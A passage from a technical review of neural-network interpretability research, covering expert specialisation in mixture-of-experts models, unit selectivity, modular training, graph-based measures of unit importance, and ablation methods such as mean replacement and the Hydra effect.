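Lasy and colleagues call this "superposed specialisation" and suggest two reasons for it. The first is that two unrelated concepts seldom occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference, as in the two-unit example. The second is the usual penalty for using the experts unevenly. If most of the text in a training batch is about chess, the penalty pushes the router to spread the chess tokens over all the experts, and each expert then has to handle other subjects too.

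The two studies may disagree partly because they looked at different activity. Herbst and colleagues started from each expert's strongest outputs, much as Elhage and colleagues did with neurons, and an expert could have one obvious job when its output is strongest and several others the rest of the time. Lasy and colleagues' descriptions, which combined many features, scored 0.60 for OLMoE, though on a different test. Ye and colleagues agree with Lasy and colleagues that single experts are polysemantic, and propose the sequence of experts as the better unit to interpret.

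Even a perfectly coherent group of tokens can be uninteresting. When Ye and colleagues clustered tokens using only the information that routers can't see, at least 95 per cent of the clusters passed an automated test of interpretability. But ten tokens sampled from a cluster included only 1.1 different tokens on average, so most clusters were just repetitions of one word.

### Designing experts for readable neurons

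*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-X, a model designed for sparse activity. Its neurons use ReLU, which turns negative values into exact zeros, and its router favours the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons.

MoE-X and several other networks were trained on records of chess games, so their neurons' activity could be compared with the known position on the board. "Coverage" measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the position, averaged over the facts. "Reconstruction" measures how well the whole board can be recovered from the neurons' activity. All the networks below had nearly the same prediction loss and the same number of active parameters.

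| Network | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, with GELU (rarely exactly zero) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet-HD, designed for monosemantic experts | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X did best on both measures, by a clear margin on reconstruction. On ordinary text, a small version predicted better than GPT-2 Small, though it used more active parameters. Its neurons were about as easy to describe as autoencoder features. This is a success for building interpretability into a network.

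The results for sparsity itself are more mixed. Replacing GELU with ReLU in the experts cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. Reconstruction rose by about 0.1, but single neurons matched single facts about as well as before. Coverage fell from 0.424 to 0.418 with the ordinary router and rose from 0.404 to 0.428 with the new one. In the dense network, ReLU lowered both scores. Yang and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that sparser activity usually improved coverage, but that the sparsest networks weren't always the best.

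Width may matter more. In those experiments, a dense network with 8,192 neurons in a layer reached a coverage of 0.53. The mixtures of experts have 16,384 neurons in all, four times as many as the dense networks in the table. Because the measure uses the best neuron for each fact, having more neurons gives a network an advantage.

SoLU and Monet were both designed to make units more interpretable, but they scored below the ordinary dense network. Yang and colleagues conclude that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong empirical support.

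### Selective units that a network can do without

Even when a unit clearly prefers one kind of input, the network may not need it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this in networks that classify images. They measured each unit's preference for one class with the index

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

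Ablating a selective unit can be misleading, because another unit may perform the same function. Leavitt and Morcos instead added the average index to the training objective to penalise or reward selectivity as the network learned. These are their results for ResNet18, a standard image network, on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Training | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 51.57% |
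| Moderate penalty | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Stronger penalty | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary |
| Strong reward | higher than ordinary | about 25% |

The network did better when its units were less selective and much worse when training pushed selectivity up. In a smaller network trained on an easier set of images, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2 points of accuracy. They also checked whether the selectivity had merely moved into combinations of units, but it had fallen there too.

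Most units were also strongly selective without being sparsely active. Even after rewards for selectivity had noticeably reduced accuracy, these units were active on at least 80 per cent of inputs.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, help to explain why networks learn selective units. In ResNet-50, a larger image network, selectivity rose sharply at the start of training and then fell in the early and middle layers. Suppressing it from the beginning harmed the final accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth pass through the data onwards made little difference. In the trained network, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. A selective unit may therefore be left over from early training or essential to the trained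 network, depending on its layer.

These experiments cover only image classifiers and preferences for whole classes. A monosemantic unit that detects fur would get a low index because it would respond to many animals. The results show that we can't infer a unit's importance from a strong class preference, but they don't show that monosemantic units are unimportant.

### INN's 30 per cent

Salomon's cut-off of 0.1 for near-zero activity means little unless we know the scale of the activations. Suppose a ReLU unit takes the values 0.08, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.8 on four inputs, so that one of the four is below 0.1. If we halve the unit's incoming weights and bias and double its outgoing weights, the network computes the same outputs, but two of the four values are now below 0.1. If we instead double the incoming weights and bias and halve the outgoing weights, the outputs are again unchanged, but none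 of the values is below 0.1.

Other language models have this problem too. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that methods relying on exact zeros don't apply directly to modern models. They instead study how much sparsity a model tolerates, so what counts as "near zero" depends on the model's behaviour. For INN, one could set every activation below 0.1 to zero and measure how much the predictions worsen.

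The units' mean activation, which ranges from 0.31 to 0.68, is the only clue to INN's scale. If Salomon measured both figures the same way, the cut-off is between about a seventh and a third of a unit's mean. An activation just below it would be low for that unit, but not obviously negligible.

Low activity can also mark a unit that the network doesn't use. When Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders, they had to reset some units that had stopped firing altogether, which were as sparse as possible but useless. But the model in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* had only 3 unused experts out of 8,192. INN probably has no completely silent units, because a unit with a mean of at least 0.31 can't always be below 0.1. An active unit can still have no effect, though, if later steps don't use its output.

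Salomon's two signs of specialisation also point to different units. Units 2, 8 and 13 are the "specialists" with low connectivity, while units 3, 7 and 11 have the high variance that Salomon interprets as selective activation. Two random sets of three units out of 32 would have no member in common about 74 per cent of the time, so we would expect no overlap if the two signs were unrelated. Unit 7 also has the highest mean activation. It could be a specialist that fires very strongly on a few characters, or a generally active unit whose activity varies more because its values are larger.

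## Whether structural modules take on separate functions

Even if single units have no clear function, groups of units might. The graph that Kosowski and colleagues recovered from BDH divides into modules, but Newman's Q measures only how cleanly the connections divide, not whether each module does a separate part of the work. To test that, researchers have built small networks whose wiring they control and trained them on tasks whose parts they know.

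### Two modules and two digits

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether structural modules take on separate functions. Their network had two modules, each a recurrent network of 25 neurons. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to identify the first module's digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and the second module's digit otherwise.

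This task seems ideal for specialisation. Suppose module A receives a 3 and module B receives an 8. A has to recognise the 3, but it needs only one bit from B, indicating whether B's digit is even.

Within a module, all the neurons are connected. Between the modules, Béna and Goodman varied the fraction *p* of the 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction. The share of connections inside modules is then 1/(1 + *p*), and the share expected by chance is ½, so

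$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

| Cross-connections in each direction | *p* | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.498 |

They measured how strongly each module was linked to each digit in three ways:

- Probing: freeze the trained network, then train a new classifier to identify a digit from one module's activity.
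- Ablation: train a classifier on the activity of both modules, blank out one module, and record how much worse the classifier gets at each digit.
- Correlation: compare a module's activity on pairs of examples that have one digit in common. The more similar the activity, the stronger the link to that digit.

Each score is rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. A module's specialisation *F* is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialisation is

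$$F = \frac{|F_A - F_B|}{2}$$

For example, suppose a probe on module A identifies A's own digit 91 per cent of the time and B's digit 55 per cent of the time. Chance is 10 per cent, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and $F_A$ is 0.4. If the two accuracies are swapped for a probe on module B, $F_B$ is −0.4 and the network's score is 0.4.

### Weak specialisation at high modularity

All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, but rose sharply as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. An early preprint of this work reported little specialisation at a Q of 0.35 and a clear rise only above about 0.49 on two measures, but it used larger modules and partly different measures. The published paper shows the same pattern without those thresholds.

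Plotting specialisation against Q makes its rise look more sudden than it is. Cutting the cross-connections from 69 to one greatly reduces how much the modules can communicate, but changes Q by less than 0.1. Béna and Goodman note that the relationship is clearer when they plot specialisation against *p* on a logarithmic scale.

Each of the 69 connections between the modules transmits a number at every step, and identifying a digit takes only 3.3 bits. A module therefore has plenty of room to send its whole digit rather than just "even" or "odd". Because each module is densely connected inside, a signal can travel from any neuron in one module to any neuron in the other within three steps, even through a single cross-connection. A network can therefore look very modular by its connection counts while its modules share nearly all the information they need to.

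All three measures depend on which digit a module's activity carries information about, but a module can carry information that it doesn't use. If A receives the identity of B's digit but uses only its parity, A will still look less specialised. The scores may therefore understate how separate the modules' functions are.

In a preprint of their paper, Béna and Goodman (2024) wrote that structural modularity "is not sufficient" for engineers who want specialised modules. In the published version, they wrote slightly more cautiously that it "could prove insufficient", and added that Q may not be the best measure of structure.

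### Scarcity, separable inputs and timing

Béna and Goodman then looked for conditions under which the modules did specialise. One was that the two digits be reasonably independent. If the digits usually match, a module that can identify its own digit can usually identify the other too, and specialisation disappears. Giving the modules letters from two separate sets increased specialisation.

Scarce resources also helped the modules specialise, but which resource mattered depended on the modules' inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of cross-connections mattered most, since information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on module size. The modules divided the work only when they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone.

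The second case, where both modules see the whole input, is the better test of whether learning produces a division of labour, because any division has to come from training. When each module sees only one digit, the designer has already divided most of the work between them.

How the modules' outputs were combined also mattered. In some networks, each module produced its own output and the network used the more confident one. One module then often learned both digits and determined most of the network's answers, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably a kind of specialisation, but their measures don't detect it because they only measure whether a module favours one digit.

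Specialisation also changed while the network was running. With fixed pictures and many cross-connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy pictures, it kept falling, presumably because each step gave the modules new information to exchange. When the digits appeared at different times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other module's digit.

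In these networks, a module with fixed weights could carry information about one digit at one step and both digits at the next, so its function depended on the time step. This complicates one attraction of communication graphs, that a unit can keep the same weights in every round.

### Modules that have to find their own work

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied networks that have to learn which module should do what, and compared them with networks that were given the right answer. To know the right answer, they generated their own data. In the simplest version, each example consists of two numbers and a label that indicates which rule applies. Each rule combines the numbers with different weights:

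$$y = \alpha_c\, x_1 + \beta_c\, x_2$$

One rule might be $2x_1 + x_2$ and another $x_1 - x_2$, so the numbers 5 and 3 would give 13 under the first rule and 2 under the second. Similar tasks exist for attention and recurrent networks.

Mittal and colleagues compared four designs. The modular networks had as many modules as rules, and each network's output was a weighted average of its modules' answers.

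| Design | How the network weights its modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | No modules, just one large network |
| Modular | Learns the weights from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | Learns the weights from the rule label alone |
| GT-Modular | Always gives full weight to the module assigned to that rule |

They trained about 20,000 networks, with between 2 and 32 rules, and measured two ways in which modules can fail to divide the work. One is collapse, where some modules go unused. For *R* equally common rules, a simple measure is

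$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the average weight of module *m*. The other is poor specialisation, where modules don't stick to particular rules. One of three measures of this is

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(\text{module};\,\text{rule})}{\log R}$$

where *I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing the rule reduces our uncertainty about which module is active. For both measures, 0 is ideal. Here are the values for three made-up patterns with four rules and four modules.

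| Pattern | Collapse, *C* | Poor specialisation, *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module is unused and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

The networks with the correct assignment usually performed best, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks that learned their own assignment specialised more than they would have with random weights, but far less than the networks with the correct assignment. They also left some modules underused. Both problems got worse as the number of rules increased.

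Giving the network only the rule label when it chose its modules helped slightly. The label is all a network needs to choose perfectly, since it could match label 1 to module 1, label 2 to module 2, and so on. The difficulty must therefore lie mainly in training rather than in missing or distracting information. A module that happens to do well on two rules early in training likely gets more weight on both, and so keeps improving at both.

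In the simplest of these networks, the modules exchange no messages, and the network combines only their final answers. The wiring could hardly be more modular, but it doesn't show whether a module handles one rule, several or none.

Ordinary training also provides little incentive to fix this when the task is simple. Learned modules usually beat the monolithic network by only a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic network did about as well or sometimes better. The setup also favored modular networks in other ways, since they had unlimited data and the right number of modules. A designer working with ordinary text doesn't know how many rules there are or which one applies to a given sentence.

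### A theory of when modules specialise

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out how accurate a designer has to be when assigning work to modules by hand in linear networks, which only multiply and add. These networks can't do much, but one can write down exactly how they learn.

One of the tasks has eight objects, one for each combination of size, shape and colour. The input gives an object's three features and a tag unique to that object. Some outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to each object. The network can produce the feature-based outputs by using the features or by memorising which outputs go with each tag. Both methods fit the training data, but only the first works on objects the network hasn't seen.

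Using features alone, a network can learn the whole mapping from three independent examples, whereas a network that relies on the tags has to be trained on all eight objects. Four objects picked at random include three independent examples 91 per cent of the time.

Jarvis and colleagues showed that a linear network with one hidden layer learns each pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs separately, along an S-shaped curve:

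$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{\lambda}{\delta\,\pi_0}\right)e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}$$

Here $\pi(t)$ is how strongly the network has learned the pattern by time *t*, starting from a small value $\pi_0$. λ is the strength of the correlation between inputs and outputs, δ measures how much the inputs vary along the pattern, and τ sets the speed of learning. The network learns the pattern sooner when λ is larger.

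The strongest pattern links both the features and the tags to both kinds of output. In one of the paper's examples, the three values of λ are 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22, so the network learns this mixed pattern about three times as fast as the next one. As the network learns to use the features, it also learns to use the tags. Dividing the network into modules can prevent this only if the division is right.

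| What the designer separates | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Features and tags both affect both kinds of output |
| The outputs only | Tags still affect the feature-based outputs |
| The inputs and the outputs | Only features affect the feature-based outputs |

If even one object-specific output ends up in the module for feature-based outputs, the module goes back to behaving like a dense network.

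Jarvis and colleagues tested the idea on a non-linear image network. They trained it on images of three handwritten digits side by side, to classify each digit and also to classify the whole number as one of 1,000 labels. In a dense network, learning the whole-number labels interfered with learning the digits. When the researchers split the network into two halves, one for each kind of label, the half that classified separate digits did well on new images. Both halves received the entire image, so this experiment tests only the separation of outputs.

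Here a module counts as specialised only if it ignores all irrelevant inputs. A module that mostly uses features and slightly uses tags would fail, although an interpretability researcher might be happy to find one. The theory also covers only one family of artificial datasets. Still, it makes the results of Mittal and colleagues more worrying. If modules need an accurate division of the task, and training is bad at finding one, then the designer has to know the task's structure beforehand, and we mostly learn from the graph what the designer already knew.

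### Paths of several steps

A defender of communication graphs could reply that these experiments measure the wrong part of the structure. In a recurrent network, a signal usually passes through several units before it affects the output, so the strength of a single connection can be misleading. Suppose an input reaches an output by two routes, one with strengths 0.8 and 0.5 and the other with strengths 0.8 and −0.5. All four connections are strong, but the total effect is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.

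In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) therefore measured whole paths. They trained recurrent networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. In the basic task, the inputs form four groups of four noisy signals, and the network must estimate the average of each group over five time steps. Other tasks require it to subtract, add or multiply the groups' averages.

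To count the paths, they put all the network's weights into one matrix *W*. The entries of $W^k$ give the total strength of all paths with exactly *k* steps. They then added up the paths that were short enough to affect the output:

$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{6} (0.8\,W^*)^k$$

where $W^*$ is *W* divided by its largest eigenvalue, and the factor of 0.8 makes longer paths count for less. Finally, they compared the paths from inputs to outputs with the ideal solution to each task, and did the same for the weights between hidden units. The table gives the average correlations over ten networks.

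| Task | Multi-step paths | Hidden weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The contrast is striking, but the comparison is biased against the hidden weights because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. The fourth hidden unit, for example, need not correspond to the fourth input. The hidden units could form four perfect modules, and the correlation would still be low if each module's units were scattered through the list. Sorting the units into groups before comparing would fix this.

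The high correlations for paths also don't show what any hidden unit or group of units does. If a network is linear, the *k*-step paths from an input to an output give exactly the effect of that input at one particular time step, so adding up the paths is close to calculating what the whole network does. The correlations therefore confirm that the networks solved their tasks, and show that one can see this from the weights without running any data.

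Sharma and colleagues also used paths to train networks. The usual way to encourage sparse wiring is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the weights. They replaced it with a penalty on paths from inputs to outputs:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \beta \sum_{i,o} |R_{io}|$$

They calculated *R* for the penalty from *W* itself, because a network could otherwise make its paths appear smaller just by raising the largest eigenvalue. They trained ten networks at each of ten values of β on two tasks, and did the same with the L1 penalty.

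On both tasks, the best networks with the path penalty had lower test errors and larger weights, but weaker paths, than the best networks with the L1 penalty. As the penalties grew stronger, the L1 networks soon got much worse, while the path-penalty networks lost little accuracy. This is decent evidence that the path penalty removes less of what the network needs.

It is less clear whether the remaining paths are easier to interpret. In the second task, the signal arrived only at every other step, with noise in between. The path penalty weakened the paths that carried the signal and left the noise paths mostly unchanged. Sharma and colleagues describe this as sparsity that matches the task, but one might have hoped that the penalty would weaken the noise paths instead.

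Sharma and colleagues also suggest an explanation for Béna and Goodman's earlier results. Modules in the wiring should have separate functions only if the multi-step paths also stay within the modules. This seems plausible, since even one connection between dense modules creates many paths between them. Computing the paths in networks with different values of Q would test the idea, but Sharma and colleagues leave this for later work.

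### Training networks to be modular

Other researchers train networks to form modules, hoping to make them easier to interpret. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) presents ways to do this with little loss of accuracy in simple layered networks. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gives each neuron a position in space, penalises long connections, and swaps neurons during training to shorten them further, so that modules become visible in a drawing of the network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning and adds methods for finding the modules and working out what they do.

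A neat drawing is not proof of separate functions, however. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, tested for them more directly. They divided layers into modules of equal size and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them:

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside modules}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

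When they split an ordinary image network into two modules as cleanly as their algorithm could, *C* was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. With the reward, *C* could be much higher. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component completely divided.

Golechha and colleagues initially reported that the modules in their image networks specialised in different kinds of object, but they conclude in the revised paper that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". For example, when they used chemistry questions from several categories to train a version of Google's Gemma model to be modular, no module specialised in a category, and the model performed worse.

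The results for GPT-2 were more mixed. With four modules in a layer, most predictions that a single module could get right could be made by only one or two of them. In an ordinary model, three or four could often make the same prediction. But for 80 per cent of the samples, no module could make the right prediction alone, a much higher share than in the ordinary model. The smaller overlap might therefore indicate a division of labour, or each module might just be weaker on its own, in which case fewer would succeed on any given example whether or not they had different jobs.

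The one clear benefit of modular training was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues searched for the circuit behind each label in an image task, and the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61 per cent more parameters than the modular network's. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected different modules, so removing those connections can't explain the difference. Smaller circuits leave less to inspect, but these would still need the faithfulness checks that Drori applied to sparse transformers.

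Separate jobs and smaller circuits can thus come apart, and a study of image transformers found a similar split. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged units on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours:

$$\text{penalty} = \alpha \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

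For each of 20 kinds of object, the researchers identified the 16 units that responded most strongly to it. They copied these units' activity from a picture of that object into the network as it processed a different picture, then did the same with 16 random units and compared the effects on the output.

| Measurement | No penalty | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect compared with random units | 1.68 times | 2.27 times | 2.79 times |
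| Average selectivity of single units (0 to 1) | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Average distance between the 16 units on the grid | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The penalty gave the most responsive units more influence, but single units became no more selective. Ranka and colleagues call the sets of 16 "topographic clusters", which overstates how clustered they are. They chose the units by activity, not position, and random units would be 10.62 apart on average, so even the strongest penalty brought the 16 only slightly closer together. The weaker penalty increased their influence without moving them measurably closer. A unit's position on the grid therefore remained a poor guide to its function.

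### How far these conditions apply to INN and BDH

In the toy networks, wiring predicted function best when the task had clearly separable parts, the modules had little spare capacity and communicated little, and each module received only the information for its own part. INN appears to meet few of these conditions. Its units all receive the same character and can all read one another in every round, which resembles the layout where Béna and Goodman found the weakest specialisation.

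BDH is harder to judge. Its modules appear in a graph that omits more than 99.9 per cent of the block's connections. If a few dozen cross-connections can mix the work of two small modules, the omitted connections might do the same in BDH. But language is far more demanding than recognising two digits, and a module of a few hundred neurons can't learn all of it. This shortage of capacity could lead modules to divide the work even though they communicate freely. We can't tell from experiments with 25-neuron modules which effect is stronger in a language model.

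## Testing whether a unit's place in the graph reveals its role

In the two-module experiments, researchers designed the tasks, so they knew which parts the modules could divide between them. Nobody knows the corresponding parts for a network trained on ordinary text or photographs. Researchers instead use a graph measurement to choose some units, interfere with them, and compare the damage with that from interfering with random units. If the chosen units cause more damage, the measurement picks out units that matter. The damage shows what a unit does only if it is also narrow and researchers can predict where it will appear.

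### Removing clusters from image networks

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on layered image classifiers. They treated each neuron as a node and weighted each edge by the strength of the connection or, in a second version, by how closely the two neurons' activity was correlated. An algorithm then divided the graph into 16 or 32 tightly connected clusters. The researchers removed a cluster's neurons from one layer, measured the fall in accuracy, and did the same with 19 random groups of equal size from that layer.

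A cluster can therefore rank anywhere from 1st (most damaging) to 20th. The ranks of all *n* clusters in a network give the score

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\frac{\text{rank}_i - \tfrac{1}{2}}{20}$$

If the clusters were no different from random groups, *F* would be about 0.98. It ranged from 1.10 to 2.54, so more clusters were highly important than we would expect by chance.

But *F* depends heavily on how many clusters rank 1st. If four of ten clusters rank 1st and the other six rank 20th, *F* is 1.49, even though those six do less damage than any random group. Hod and colleagues similarly found an *F* of 1.50 when they clustered a network by its weights after training it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but the typical cluster did only about half as much damage as a random group. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, the typical cluster did about one and a half times as much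 damage as a random group.

Removing a cluster rarely hurt accuracy on only a few classes. On average, the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit classes was smaller for clusters than for random groups in every network tested. If a cluster specialised in recognising cats, removing it should hurt accuracy on cats much more than on trucks. The clusters may have had roles that cut across classes. A single artificial image could usually excite all of a cluster's neurons more strongly than it could excite a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features.

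The random groups matched the clusters in size and layer, but not in how strongly their neurons were connected. Removing a cluster might do more damage just because it cuts more connections. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) shows how to control for this in a simulation of brain-like neurons. It compares removing the best-connected 7.5 per cent of excitatory neurons, the hubs, with removing the same number of random neurons, and with removing as many random connections as are lost with the hubs. Both control networks still responded in unison about 25 milliseconds after a stimulus. The network without hubs gave a weak, scattered response that peaked after about 100 milliseconds. The number of neurons or connections removed can't explain that difference.

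### Finding the weights that a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a function and looked for the part of the network that performs it. They trained a network, froze its weights, and gave each weight an on/off switch. They then trained only the switches on a single subtask, with a penalty for leaving them on. The resulting "mask" keeps the weights needed for the subtask. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest.

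In one experiment, a network received four two-digit numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. An efficient network could learn addition once and use it for both pairs. The table shows the results of applying the mask for *a* + *b*. Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.

| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
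|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those needed for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All the others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Those needed for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All the others | 2% | 100% |

Both networks had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. In another experiment, where addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights, mainly in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on the operation. So two groups of units in different parts of a graph may do the same job, and we couldn't tell this from their positions.

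They also found weights in image classifiers that mattered mostly for a single class. Such parts can evidently exist even though clustering by connections, as Hod and colleagues did, seldom finds them. But a mask is found by searching, and the nonsense circuits in weight-sparse transformers show that a search can find a mechanism that the full network doesn't use. Inverting the mask helps guard against this by testing whether the network fails without those weights.

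### Hubs in language models

Later studies have applied graph measurements to much larger networks. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a graph by linking neurons whose activity was correlated, as He and colleagues did in vision-language models. In a middle layer, they then set the most connected 1 per cent of neurons to zero and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

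Across five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, removing the hubs lowered accuracy by 45.4 to 69.8 per cent. Removing random neurons lowered it by less than 1 per cent, and removing the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20 per cent. These falls are probably relative to the starting score. If so, a model that started at 80 per cent accuracy and had the largest fall would end at 24 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options. The hubs clearly matter, but such general damage doesn't show what any of them does.

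At the other extreme, disabling the 10 per cent of neurons with the fewest connections in one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by only 2.86 per cent. Salomon would call such units specialists. They could serve narrow functions that a broad exam hardly tests, or do very little.

In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, how well a graph predicts a unit's importance depends on what its edges measure. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) scores units using a graph built from their activity, and removing high-scoring groups caused much larger losses than removing low-scoring ones. But in *Shannon observables* (2025), the size of a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights did not consistently predict the damage from removing it. An information-based measure did, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.83 depending on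 the layer.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, linked parts of Llama-based language models to skills. They found communities of parts, each with its own mix of skills, but the mixes did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. Further training of only the community linked to a set of skills gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training a random set of parts of the same size. This is weak evidence against a strict division of labour, because parts that did not originally perform a skill may still be able to learn it.

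### Deleting a message or swapping it

Setting a unit to zero is a crude test of its role. Suppose unit X always sends 10, while unit Y sends 8 just after a space and 2 everywhere else. If a sixth of positions follow a space, Y's average is 3. Here is what the other units receive at a position after a space when we interfere with X or Y.

| Intervention | X's message | Y's message |
|---|---|---|
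| None | 10 | 8 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 |
| Replace with the average | 10 | 3 |
| Swap in the message from the middle of a word | 10 | 2 |

Deleting X may wreck the network because later steps have always received a 10 from it. X would then look like an important source of information, although it sends the same message for every input. Averaging and swapping both leave its message at 10, so they show that nothing depends on variation in that message.

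Y never sends 0 or 3 in normal use, so the network's response to them may be meaningless. Y often sends the swapped value, 2. Swapping also lets us predict that, if Y signals the start of a word, the network will now favour letters that occur in the middle of words. It still creates an unusual combination, because Y's message now conflicts with the other units' messages.

Real language models contain components like X. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activation values that can be thousands of times larger than the median. They changed these values in one layer and measured average accuracy on five tests.

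| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-7B, at most four values caused this collapse. The tokens where they occur also receive most of the attention in later layers. A component can therefore be essential and receive much attention while making the same contribution whatever the input.

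This may also explain some of the hubs that Zheng and colleagues found, because a few enormous values could make neurons look strongly connected. For example, if two neurons have the values (1,000, 1, 2, 1) and (800, 2, 1, 2) on four tokens, their correlation is above 0.999, but on the last three tokens alone it is −1. Nearly 40 of the neurons studied were hubs on every text, as we would expect from a fixed offset, though a general-purpose processor could be just as stable. Replacing the hubs' values with their averages would help to distinguish these two explanations, but the experiment on MMLU only set them to zero.

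Even a hub whose message varies may only be relaying information from other units. If A's information reaches C only through B, removing B also removes A's contribution to C. We would need to swap A's and B's messages separately and check whether B changes the information or only relays it.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also make an important unit look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. To disable a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. They used 15 such prompts because the effect of a single swap varied a lot.

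They distinguished a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the predicted word, from its total effect, which includes every later change. With the same sign for both quantities,

$$\text{total change} = \text{direct change} + \text{compensation}$$

Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, so disabling it should lower the score by 10. If later layers compensate by adding 7, the score falls by only 3, and someone who measures just the total change will underestimate the layer's effect. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle layers.

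Some of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual, so the researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that regrows its heads. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less. The model compensated even though it had trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of teaching networks to compensate for random losses.

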